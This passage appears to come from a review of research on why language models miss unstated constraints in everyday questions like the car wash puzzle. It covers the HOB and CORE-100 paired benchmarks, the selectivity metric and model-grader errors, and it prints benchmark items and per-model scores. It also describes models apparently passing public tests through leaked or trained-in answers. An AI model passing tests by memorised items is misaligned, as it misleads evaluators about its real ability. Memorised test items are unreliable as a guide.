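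Claude 3 Opus called the altered question the classic problem and didn't point out that the opened door was missing. One could argue that a user who leaves out this detail has probably misremembered the puzzle, but that defence would be more convincing if the models mentioned the omission before answering the usual version. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that it is rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether the content calls for one.

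The account explains why memorising a riddle helps a model answer the original but hurts it on an altered version. It can hold even if the exact question isn't in the training data, because a model can learn which answers usually follow questions of a certain kind.

But the Alice results show that the probability of the answer alone can't explain the failures. The question about the total number of girls has the same answer, M + 1, with the same numbers, and models answered it reliably. If they failed simply because a number such as seven is an unlikely answer, they should have failed there too. Success must depend on how strongly the whole question suggests the answer, and the account gives no way to tell in advance which questions will suggest it strongly enough. It therefore explains failures on famous puzzles better than it predicts failures on new ones.

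### Did models learn the car wash question?

The car wash question is strong evidence that models' failures don't come only from recalling known solutions. Most of the models Wunderlich tested failed it in the month it spread, and there was no famous earlier version for them to confuse it with. They may have learned from other text that people usually walk short distances, but that is a general association, not a memory of a particular puzzle.

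The correct answers that month didn't come from recall either. Five models answered correctly every time while the question was still spreading, and a company could hardly have collected the online discussion, trained a model on it and released the model within those few weeks.

Later successes are harder to interpret. In IBM's article about the question, Marina Danilevsky says that it no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and has "been learned." She gives no test results. An existing model could benefit from the Reddit discussion only through a web search or further training. A newer model might have been trained on the discussion, or it might be better at such questions.

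In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks tried 20 systems, apparently after the question had become well known. Twelve gave the correct answer, though six of those were too wordy for full marks, and eight failed. ChatGPT 5.3 began its reply with "Drive" and then concluded that walking was more efficient. The 60% success rate is higher than the 21% in Wunderlich's single-run test, but the systems and the wording were different, so the comparison doesn't show that any model had learned the answer.

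The Alice question is a better example of what can happen after a test becomes public. Nezhurina and colleagues released it in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, answered nearly every version correctly, even when Bob replaced Alice, but it did much worse on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original question had leaked into the model's training data. This is uncertain because the model came out only a few weeks after the question.

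The researchers then produced the same pattern deliberately by further training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice question. Before this training, the model got almost every Alice question wrong. Afterward, it answered most versions correctly, including those with Bob in place of Alice, but still did poorly on the version with both Alice and Bob. It had learned more than a single answer, since it could handle different numbers and a different name, but not enough to solve a closely related problem.

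If the same thing happened with the car wash question, newer models would get it right but still fail on unfamiliar questions that depend on an unstated condition. The July 2026 test by Wu and colleagues provides some evidence of this. Its 1,145 questions are about plans that can't work, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to help with the plan 54.8% of the time. When the plan failed because a tool lacked a necessary property, it did so 30.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the car wash question correctly every time in February, scored 27.2%.

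These scores understate how well models handle such questions in general, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a model had failed. Their questions also require a model to reject the whole plan, while the car wash question includes an option that works. They didn't test the same models on the car wash question, so the results can't show whether models that answer it correctly also do well on these questions.

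A clearer test would give a new model the original car wash question, similar questions about unfamiliar objects, and the version where the user only wants to buy a gift card. A model that had learned to check what the errand requires should get all of them right. One that had only memorised the viral answer would probably recommend driving even to buy the gift card.

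## Do models answer the obvious cue instead of the question?

Wrong answers to the car wash question mostly gave the short distance, 50 metres, as the reason to walk, so the models may have been responding only to the distance. This would be surface-heuristic substitution, which means answering by a rule that a cue suggests ("if it's close, walk") instead of working out what the errand requires. Tang explains the difficulty of BrainBench's hardest categories this way, and Wu and colleagues call the same pattern "salience bias".

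Li and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the distance to the car wash, and the results support much of this account. All seven models became less inclined to walk as the distance increased, although the car has to be there at any distance. But the errand also affected their choices, so they did not entirely ignore the constraint.

### Answering an easier question

The idea of substitution comes from the psychology of judgement. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, argue that people often respond to a difficult question by answering an easier one instead, which they call attribute substitution. They distinguish quick, associative thinking from slow thinking that follows rules. In the bat-and-ball problem, subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 is easier than solving the problem as stated and gives the common wrong answer of 10 cents.

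For the car wash, the easier question is whether 50 metres is a comfortable walk. But the comparison with people is loose because the original question isn't difficult. If models substitute an easier question here, it's probably because the distance strongly suggests an answer.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, describes a related idea in machine learning. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended reasoning. The word "not" was a shortcut in Niven and Kao's test of arguments. Distance is different, because on most errands it is a good reason to walk or drive. A model therefore has to recognise when something else matters more, rather than learn to ignore distance.

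If models answer based on the cue, stronger cues should cause more errors. The cue should also affect the answer in the same way whether or not the hidden constraint applies, because the rule "if it's close, walk" doesn't depend on the errand.

### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five were Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Running the models themselves let the researchers read the probabilities directly instead of sampling many replies. They added "Final:" after each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

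s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The model favours walking if the score is positive and driving if it is negative, and has no preference if it is zero. With natural logarithms, a score of +2.2 means walking is nine times as likely as driving, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, which means odds of nine to one to about a million to one in favour of walking. Larger models were not consistently better. The six models did almost as badly on two similar errands: filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Over all three errands, they favoured driving on 9 of 108 prompts.

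The tyre errand is a weaker test than the other two. Li and colleagues count driving as the right answer, but elsewhere in the paper they use driving on a flat tyre as an example of what not to do.

The main experiment varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps, each about double the last. It did the same with a control question about going to a coffee shop, where the decision should depend on distance. A sensible answer is to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but to drive to the car wash at every distance.

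These invented scores show what each account predicts:

| | 100 m | 2 km | 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Car wash, if the constraint has no effect | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Car wash, if the constraint is one consideration among others | +3 | −3 | −9 |
| Car wash, if the constraint settles the matter | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The real results resembled the third row. In every model, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. No model produced a flat curve. The correlation (r) between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion. It was also at least 0.80 for the petrol station and the tyre shop.

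The shift towards driving ranged from 2.0 points, which divides the odds of walking by about 7, to 10.1 points, which divides them by about 24,000. Despite this shift, six models still chose walking at short distances because they favoured it so strongly there. They switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

All seven models would therefore give the right advice if the car wash were 5 kilometres away. A tester who asked only about that distance might conclude that the models understood the errand.

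The correlations show whether two curves move together but not whether they are equally steep. If the coffee score fell from +6 to −6 while the car wash score fell only from −4.9 to −5.1, r could still be close to 1, even though distance would barely affect the car wash answer. This limitation doesn't affect the conclusion about the six models that failed, since distance reversed their answers, but it matters more for the seventh model.

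### Why GPT-OSS-120B chose driving

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six phrasings of the 100-metre car wash question, with an average score of −2.4, or odds of about eleven to one. Across the three errands, it was right on 16 of 18 prompts. From accuracy alone, it would seem to be the only model that accounted for the need to bring the car.

Li and colleagues argue that the model that answered correctly got there in the same way that the others reached the wrong answer. Its car wash curve also fell with distance, with a correlation of 0.92. But its initial preference for walking was weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away it scored +0.9, which makes walking only about two and a half times as probable as driving. The car wash errand lowered its scores by about 2.5 points on average, enough to keep them below zero at every distance. The same shift would not change the answer of a model that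 began at +10.

The sloping curve alone doesn't prove this. A person who knew the car had to be there might still be slightly less sure at 10 metres than at 10 kilometres, because asking about so short a trip suggests the speaker may mean something else. Li and colleagues' formula for a decision governed by the constraint requires only that the score stay below zero at every distance, and GPT-OSS-120B meets that condition.

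GPT-OSS-120B's results on other questions are better evidence. When Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a wider set of everyday questions, it got only 31.7% right on presence constraints, the second-lowest score. If it had chosen driving by applying the rule that the thing being serviced must be at the place that services it, it should have done much better. Unlike the first test, the wider one let models write out full replies, but that would not normally make a model miss the constraint.

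### How much more does distance matter than the goal?

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave more prominence to a different result. Li and colleagues replaced either the phrase stating the goal or the phrase stating the distance, and measured how much the score changed. Across six models, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times the effect of changing the goal, which suggested that distance mattered far more than the purpose of the trip.

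Those figures came from replacing each phrase with one that contradicted it. Contradicting "100 m" both removes a reason to walk and adds a reason to drive. With neutral replacement text, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19.

The choice of wording matters a lot for Qwen3.5-27B. Contradicting the distance moved its score by 7.7 points and contradicting the goal moved it by 0.8, a ratio of more than nine. With neutral wording, the effects were nearly equal, at 2.7 points for the distance and 2.3 for the goal. The ratio is also unstable when the effect of the goal is small. If that effect rose from 0.2 to 0.4 points, the ratio would halve, even though both values are small.

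An appendix to the March version already included the results with neutral wording, which are some evidence against the idea that models disregard the goal. Replacing the goal with neutral text moved all six models towards walking, by 0.6 to 7.5 points, as we would expect if the goal had been giving them a reason to drive. Blanking out the goal or contradicting it did not shift the models' answers in a consistent direction.

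In the revised version, Li and colleagues treat these replacements only as rough evidence and base their conclusions on the distance experiment, which doesn't depend on any choice of replacement text. The revision also adds GPT-OSS-120B. The new claim, which is more modest and better supported, is that distance strongly affects the answer, but no single number measures how much more it matters than the goal.

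### Other cues and other constraints

The distance experiment covers three errands, all involving a car. To see how widely the problem occurs, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts for the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). The prompts combine four kinds of cue (a short distance, a quick method, a low price and a name that seems to fit the task) with five kinds of hidden constraint. A hidden constraint applies in 142 of them, and most of the rest are variations on these, such as versions with the constraint removed.

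Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another language model graded the replies. Its grades matched human graders' grades about 90% of the time on a sample of 300. On the 142 prompts with an active constraint, the models averaged 84.2% accuracy, from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
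|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91.1%. However, the category is small. Every model's score is a multiple of 1/180, which implies 18 prompts with ten answers each.

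Cues alone don't easily explain these differences. If only cue strength mattered, models should do about equally well on all five kinds of constraint when the cues are similar. Of the four cues, short distance had the lowest accuracy, 74.0%, but HOB pairs presence constraints only with short distances and quick methods, so the low score for distance may partly reflect the difficulty of presence constraints. In the March version, presence constraints were among the hardest with both kinds of cue.

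Some capability questions may be easier because their wording also contains a cue to the right answer. One asks whether the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs is to carry it or hire movers. "Quickest way" suggests carrying it, but "500-pound" suggests movers. A model could answer correctly by weighing these associations, without working out what the task requires. Nothing in the wording of the car wash question draws similar attention to where the car is. This explanation would fit the substitution account, though HOB wasn't designed to test it.

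Li and colleagues also used HOB to test the prediction that stronger cues cause more errors. They wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, varying the strength of the cue. In one set, the car wash is 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one, so weakening the cue removed nearly half of the errors. Twelve of the 14 models improved at each step.

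The March version had reported no such trend. Accuracy was 62.8% with strong cues, 56.2% with medium cues and 59.6% with weak ones, which Li and colleagues described as contrary to expectation. That analysis counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right. The revision uses single-try accuracy and includes only scenarios that come in all three strengths. Using the same scenarios at each strength makes the comparison fairer. But the trend appears only after the change of method and rests on 19 scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than the distance experiment.

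The weak cue can also suggest the right answer, rather than just interfering less with the model's reasoning. Most people would drive two miles even for coffee, so a model that used only distance would get that version right.

### When the prompt supplies the decisive fact

In the car wash question, the model has to supply the missing fact. If cues mislead models mainly because the relevant fact is unstated, stating it in the prompt should help. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models on 500 everyday questions that, they say, state the deciding constraint in the prompt. Each question offered two actions, one of them tempting but wrong.

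The researchers started with a large collection of word associations, the words that come to people's minds when they see another word, and looked for strong ones that could serve as misleading cues. GPT then wrote scenarios around these cues, Claude checked them, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. In one question, a new key for a mower's fuel cap is ready, and maintenance staff are waiting at the bay to read the mower's serial plate and try the key. The user asks whether to drive the mower there or walk without it. A model chose walking, even though the staff needed the mower.

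| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning mode | 182 | 36.4% |

At least one model failed 211 of the questions. Failures were most common on questions where staff had to test equipment or check a vehicle's identity, and at least one model got more than half of those wrong. These questions often involve presence constraints, so the pattern agrees with HOB, although Hu and colleagues caution that they didn't design the categories for comparison.

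Some of these "stated" constraints are only implied. The mower question says that the staff will read the serial plate, but leaves the model to infer that the mower must be there. When making the final selection, Hu and colleagues also removed questions in which the constraint was "too explicit". The results therefore show that models can fail when the prompt contains all the facts they need, but not that they disregard a plainly worded requirement. Some scenarios also use trade terms, such as a trailer's "breakaway switch", that many adults would not understand on first reading.

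Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in the training data. They suppose that a prompt activates two pairings of a feature with a kind of task. For the car wash, one pairing links a short distance with choosing how to travel, and the other links the car wash with getting the car there. In simplified form, the balance between the two answers depends on two ratios:

p(walk) / p(drive) ≈ (frequency of the distance pairing / frequency of the car wash pairing) × (confidence in "walk" given the first / confidence in "drive" given the second)

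If the distance pairing is 20 times as common in the training data as the other, and each pairing supports its own answer equally well, then walking is 20 times as probable as driving. That would be a score of about +3 on Li and colleagues' scale.

This result depends on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the pairings. But a careful reader uses the rest of the prompt to decide which feature matters in this case. Hu and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, under which the prompt can change the balance within limits. A large enough difference in frequency still produces the wrong answer under that assumption.

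They couldn't measure the frequencies because they didn't have access to the models' training data, and one of their tests counts against the simplest version of the idea. In that test, models had to decide which of two similar scientists matched a description that ruled one of them out. If the more familiar name had an advantage, models should have made more mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They made fewer in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. For example, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise.

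Hu and colleagues conclude that specific associations, such as between a person and an award, must matter more than fame. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. Without an independent measure of which associations are strong, almost any error could be attributed to a strong one.

### Do models ignore the constraint?

Some replies seem to ignore the question. Wu and colleagues quote a chatbot that called the car wash question "trickier than it sounds" and still recommended walking. The only reason it gave for driving was that the user might have difficulty walking.

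Other replies mention the constraint and recommend walking anyway. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question 20 times within a longer prompt of the kind that companies use in their products. Seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but five of those still reached the wrong conclusion. Six replies recommended driving, including the other two that mentioned the constraint. If mentioning the constraint had no connection with the advice, we would expect about two replies to mention it and recommend driving by chance (0.35 × 0.30 × 20 = 2.1). Twenty replies are too few to rule out a connection, and the count relied on matching set phrases.

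The distance experiment also shows that the constraint affects even wrong answers. At the same distance, every model favored walking less for the car wash than for the coffee shop. If the models had entirely replaced the real question with one about distance, the two curves should have been about the same. In most models, the constraint's effect was too weak to outweigh a short distance.

If models only answered the cue instead of the question, they would also be very accurate when the constraint is absent, because the cue then gives the right answer. On the HOB versions with the constraint removed, they averaged only 73.9%, although the grading was less reliable there. This suggests that models sometimes choose the more cautious option for some other reason, and testing that requires comparing paired versions of the same question.

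These results show how answers change with the wording, but not what happens inside the model. A constant shift between two curves might come from a process that adds up reasons for each answer, or from separate processes whose results combine only at the end. Only measurements of the models' internal activity could distinguish these possibilities, so Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour.

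The experiment also measured the models' answers before they could write out any reasoning, and it didn't include the leading commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91.1% on presence constraints might mean that the constraint determines its answer. Or Gemini might resemble GPT-OSS-120B, with a preference for walking weak enough that a small shift usually overcomes it. Asking Gemini about the car wash and the coffee shop many times at each distance would help distinguish these explanations, even without access to its probabilities.

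## Does a correct answer show that the model noticed the hidden constraint?

A model that recommended driving for every trip would pass the car wash question. It would fail only when the trip doesn't require the car, such as going there to buy a gift card. One correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model noticed the hidden constraint, and neither does a high score on many such questions if the cautious answer is always right.

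Asking a question in two versions, one where the hidden constraint applies and one where it doesn't, helps show whether a model noticed the constraint or just tends to be cautious. Li and colleagues tested ten models this way in July 2026, and all ten scored higher on the versions where the constraint applied than on getting both versions right. But the top five models usually answered both versions correctly in at least 80% of pairs, so most of their correct answers depended on the constraint.

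Many results in earlier sections have this weakness. Wunderlich didn't ask the 53 models about a gift card, so some of the five that always chose driving may favour driving in general. The same is true of the 71.5% of people who chose driving. Tang's presence-constraint questions also have no versions with the constraint removed.

Reading a model's explanation can help show whether it noticed the constraint, but it doesn't settle the question. Most of the correct replies in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* never mentioned the constraint. The model may have missed it or left it out because it was obvious, as a person might.

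Wu and colleagues partly avoided the problem in their test of plans that can't work. A model gets credit only if it identifies what is wrong with the plan, so refusing every request would not earn a high score. But the test includes no workable plans, so its scores don't measure how often a model would object to one.

### Scoring both versions

Li and colleagues use two probabilities, p_A and p_R. The first is the chance that a model gives the constraint-respecting answer in the active version, where that answer is right. The second is the chance that it gives the same answer in the removed version, where it is wrong. In the car wash question, p_A is how often the model says "drive" when the user wants to wash the car, and p_R is how often it says "drive" when the user wants a gift card.

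Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always says "walk" also scores 0, and so does one that flips a coin. Only a model that changes its answer when the constraint disappears can approach 1.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions. Accuracy on the removed version is 1 − p_R, so:

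balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model can make two kinds of error. It misses the constraint at a rate of 1 − p_A, and it over-applies the constraint at a rate of p_R. Ordinary accuracy, measured on active versions only, is p_A. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives:

p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

Ordinary accuracy therefore exceeds balanced accuracy by half of the rate at which the model over-applies the constraint minus the rate at which it misses it. If a model makes both errors equally often, the two scores are equal. If it over-applies the constraint more often than it misses it, ordinary accuracy makes it look better than it is.

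GPT-5.4 gave the constraint-respecting answer 91.6% of the time when the constraint applied, missing it in the other 8.4% of cases. It also over-applied the constraint, giving that answer 30.6% of the time when the constraint didn't apply. The difference between the two response rates, its selectivity, is 0.610. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy when the constraint applied (91.6%) and when it didn't (69.4%), is 80.5%, which is 11.1 points below its ordinary accuracy of 91.6%.

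One way to interpret selectivity is to suppose that GPT-5.4 correctly works out whether a constraint applies in 61% of scenarios. In the other 39%, it picks the cautious option 78% of the time, whichever version it sees. It would then be right on about 92% of active versions (61% + 0.78 × 39%) and wrong on about 31% of removed ones, which matches its actual results. If so, a third of its correct answers on active versions would come from caution alone. The real split could differ, because a model's caution may depend on the wording.

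Balanced accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash without the car leaves it unwashed. A cautious model may therefore be better for a user even if its selectivity is lower. But caution can be expensive too, for example if a model recommends hiring movers for a lamp.

### How Li and colleagues built the pairs

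HOB, Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark, had removed versions, but they did not closely match the originals. In its car wash question, the user wants a clean car before a road trip, while in the removed version the user wants a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions of a HOB question differed in length by ten words on average, so a model might have changed its answer because of a difference other than the constraint. In some removed versions, the cautious answer was still reasonable. One replaced a 500-pound gun safe with a desk lamp, and according to HOB's notes, either carrying the lamp or hiring movers would be acceptable.

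The replacement, CORE-100, has 100 pairs whose two versions differ by one small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp". The goal, the two options and the format stay the same, and the versions differ in length by at most two words. Only 4 of 100 HOB pairs would have met CORE-100's limits on length and similarity.

In each round of checks, 20 trained raters answered the questions, and five of them rated each version. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five raters chose the answer that fit the constraint when it was active, and at least four chose the other answer when it was removed. Two auditors also compared each pair and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

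Li and colleagues fixed the inclusion rules before running any model on the pairs. They later relaxed the requirement for how natural a question had to sound, but based that change only on the raters' scores.

Of 141 candidate scenarios, 54 passed in the first round, 28 in the second and 18 in the third. Some of the rejected scenarios had constraints that don't always hold. For instance, many jewellery shops replace watch batteries, and household bleach can chlorinate a pool. A model that ignored such a constraint in HOB may have been right. HOB's car wash scenario was one of 15 rejected after failing the checks even when rewritten.

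### Results for ten models

Li and colleagues asked each model every question seven times. The models had to choose between two options, and a program read their choices. The last column of the table counts the pairs in which a model's most common answer was right for both versions.

| | Right when the constraint applies (p_A) | Over-applying (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Pairs right in both versions |
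|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 63 |
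| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 41 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 100, by selection |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstates how well each one did. The difference between ordinary and balanced accuracy ranges from about 4 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 for GPT-5.4.

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest ordinary accuracy and missed no constraints, but it ranks fourth by selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions. CORE-100 has 400 prompts, because each scenario comes in two further versions that add a sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.0% of the prompts right at least five times out of seven, and it got those same prompts right all seven times, so asking again would rarely have corrected its errors.

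DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model with higher selectivity than the raters, 0.876 against 0.867. With 100 pairs, its score is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so this is effectively a tie. The raters' score also overestimates selectivity for people in general, because the same ratings were used to exclude any pair on which the raters' selectivity was below 0.6. The raters also leaned towards caution, over-applying constraints 9.8% of the time and missing them 3.5% of the time.

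A model that tends to follow the surface cue would do better on the removed versions, where the cue points to the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B showed this pattern on HOB, with 70.6% right on active versions and 87.2% on removed ones, and the March version of the paper described it as consistent with genuine reasoning. Results on the more closely matched pairs of CORE-100 correct that interpretation. There, GPT-OSS-120B did worse on the removed versions, like every other model, and its selectivity was the third lowest.

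Getting both versions right is much better evidence than getting one right, because it shows that the decisive fact changed the answer. It doesn't show how the model reached its answers. A model might associate couches with vans and lamps with carrying, and choose correctly without considering what one person can lift. The distance experiment in the previous section also suggests that a model can answer correctly because the errand's influence slightly outweighs a weak bias toward walking.

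### Presence constraints are still the hardest

Across the ten models, accuracy on active versions was 0.73 for presence constraints, compared with 0.92 for capability constraints and nearly 1.00 for the other three kinds. There are only 16 presence pairs, so the presence figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.81, but even 0.81 is below the others.

The models also over-applied presence constraints 19% of the time, slightly less often than other kinds. They missed presence constraints 27% of the time, so their ordinary accuracy of 73% understates their performance compared with their balanced accuracy of 77%. Models therefore do miss the constraint in questions like the car wash one, and over-caution is not the main reason they fail.

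Models differed greatly on these questions in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every active version right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%. GPT-5.4 got every active version of the other four kinds right, so it missed only presence constraints.

### When the grader has the wrong constraint

CORE-100 uses a program to grade answers because language models, which many studies use as graders, can make errors that distort paired results. Li and colleagues tested for such errors by having GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers that the program had already graded. They did this with and without a description of the hidden constraint in the instructions. The description came from the active version, even when the answer was to the removed version.

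The sample included 120 answers to removed versions, of which 96 were correct. With the constraint in its instructions, the grader marked 95 of those 96 wrong, so it would have reported an accuracy of under 1% instead of the true 80%. We'd expect this mistake from a grader given the information that the couch is too heavy to carry and then an answer that advises carrying a lamp. With the neutral instructions, it agreed with the program on all 120. On the other versions, it agreed with the program under both sets of instructions.

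A stronger grader might not fix this. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small models grade exam answers about as well as expensive ones when they have a good marking scheme, and that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the scheme's value. A grader that relies so heavily on its marking scheme will probably misgrade answers when the scheme was written for a different question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also cites evidence that model graders respond to irrelevant features such as answer order and prompt framing.

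The check casts doubt on reports that accuracy collapses when a constraint is absent, if the grader was a model that may have seen the constraint from the active version. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which used a model as the grader, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only about 4% of versions with the constraint removed when it used reasoning mode, compared with 60% without reasoning. One of the paper's figures for this model is an accuracy of −2%, which is impossible.

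Li, Krishnan and Padman also reported that asking GPT-5.4 to think step by step lowered its accuracy on removed versions by 47 points. On CORE-100, where a program read the answers, the same instruction lowered it by 0.3 points. A grader given the wrong constraint would produce this kind of drop, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the questions also differed and they don't specify which constraint text their grader saw.

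Results for active versions are much more reliable, since the constraint in the grader's instructions is the right one there. HOB's results for removed versions fall in between, because its grader had a note that the constraint no longer applied, but two people who regraded a sample of those answers agreed with its grades only 87% and 75% of the time. The finding that models over-apply constraints doesn't depend on these graders, because all ten models did so on CORE-100.

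### Earlier paired tests

Researchers have long used small edits to test whether a model responds to the right part of a text. In 2012, Winograd schemas did this by changing one word to switch which noun a pronoun refers to. Linguists use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced minimal pairs as a systematic test of language models in 2018. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. By 2020, the BLiMP benchmark had 67,000 such pairs.

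Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton applied the idea to meaning in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They had people edit one sentence in items from SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, so that the correct label changed. A model trained on 500,000 original items scored 90.4% on original test items but 54.3% on items whose first sentence had been edited. As with CORE-100, the score on the original items alone made the model look much better than it was.

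*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extended this from pairs to small groups of similar items, called contrast sets. A model passes a set only if it gets every item right. The last column of the CORE-100 table applies much the same standard to each model's most common answers. By that standard, GPT-5.4 passes 63 of the 100 pairs, although it gets 91.6% of answers right on the active versions.

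CORE-100 differs from these earlier tests mainly in that its edits remove an unstated requirement of an everyday task. Its scores also separate two errors: applying the requirement when it no longer holds, and missing it when it does. The earlier standard, which requires a model to get every item right, counts both as the same failure.

### Limits of CORE-100

Forcing a choice between two options makes answers easy for a program to read, but people rarely ask for advice that way. The model can't give a conditional answer, such as "drive, unless the car is already at the car wash," and it never has to tell the user that their plan won't work.

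Choosing the right option and objecting to a bad plan are evidently different skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest selectivity on CORE-100, but when given Wu and colleagues' unworkable plans, it identified the problem and declined to help only 14.4% of the time. In another 33.2% of cases, it recognised the problem and helped anyway. GPT-5.4, which ranks ninth on CORE-100, identified the problem and declined 41.2% of the time.

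Li and colleagues used Claude to draft and repair the questions. This could have favoured the two Claude models in the test, though neither came first. The questions are also only in English, although paired tests can cover many more languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) has 12,866 grammatical pairs in 33 languages. Everyday scenarios would be harder to translate, because local customs can change which answer people prefer.

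The scores are for the model versions available in July 2026 and don't include later systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

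## Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

One of Li and colleagues' paired questions asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the ten models they tested chose driving only 46% of the time. A model could fail this question because it lacks the fact that the car has to be at the shop, misinterprets the question, or has the fact but doesn't use it.

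For questions in plain text, the evidence mostly suggests that models have the relevant fact but give it too little weight. Many mistakes about pictures arise earlier, when the model extracts information from the image. Researchers have also looked for the unused fact inside two models, but their conclusions go further than their measurements support.

The three explanations make different predictions:

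| Explanation | Does the model give the fact when asked for it alone? | Does adding the fact to the prompt help? |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the fact | No | Yes |
| It doesn't take in the input | Yes, unless the fact is in the part it missed | Only if the addition repeats what it missed |
| It has the fact but doesn't use it | Yes | Usually, as a reminder |

Asking a model for a fact on its own can show whether it lacks the fact or fails to use it. Adding the fact to the prompt doesn't distinguish the two, because it should help in both cases.

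### Do models lack a model of the physical world?

Philip, who wrote SimpleBench, argues that language models "model language, not reality". In Freethink's *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why* (2024), he describes a man who puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate. The man turns the plate upside down several times to inspect the other side, then counts the vegetables, but not the fruit, left on top. The answer is zero because everything has fallen off, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered one or two.

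Philip attributes the failure to training, in which a model learns to predict the next word rather than the next event in a chain of cause and effect. So much physics is written down that predicting words is enough to do well in university exams. But Philip thinks a model can't picture the plate turning over as a reader does, and can judge which details matter only by their effect on the next word. The mention of fruit and vegetables therefore leads it to consider whether a tomato is a vegetable.

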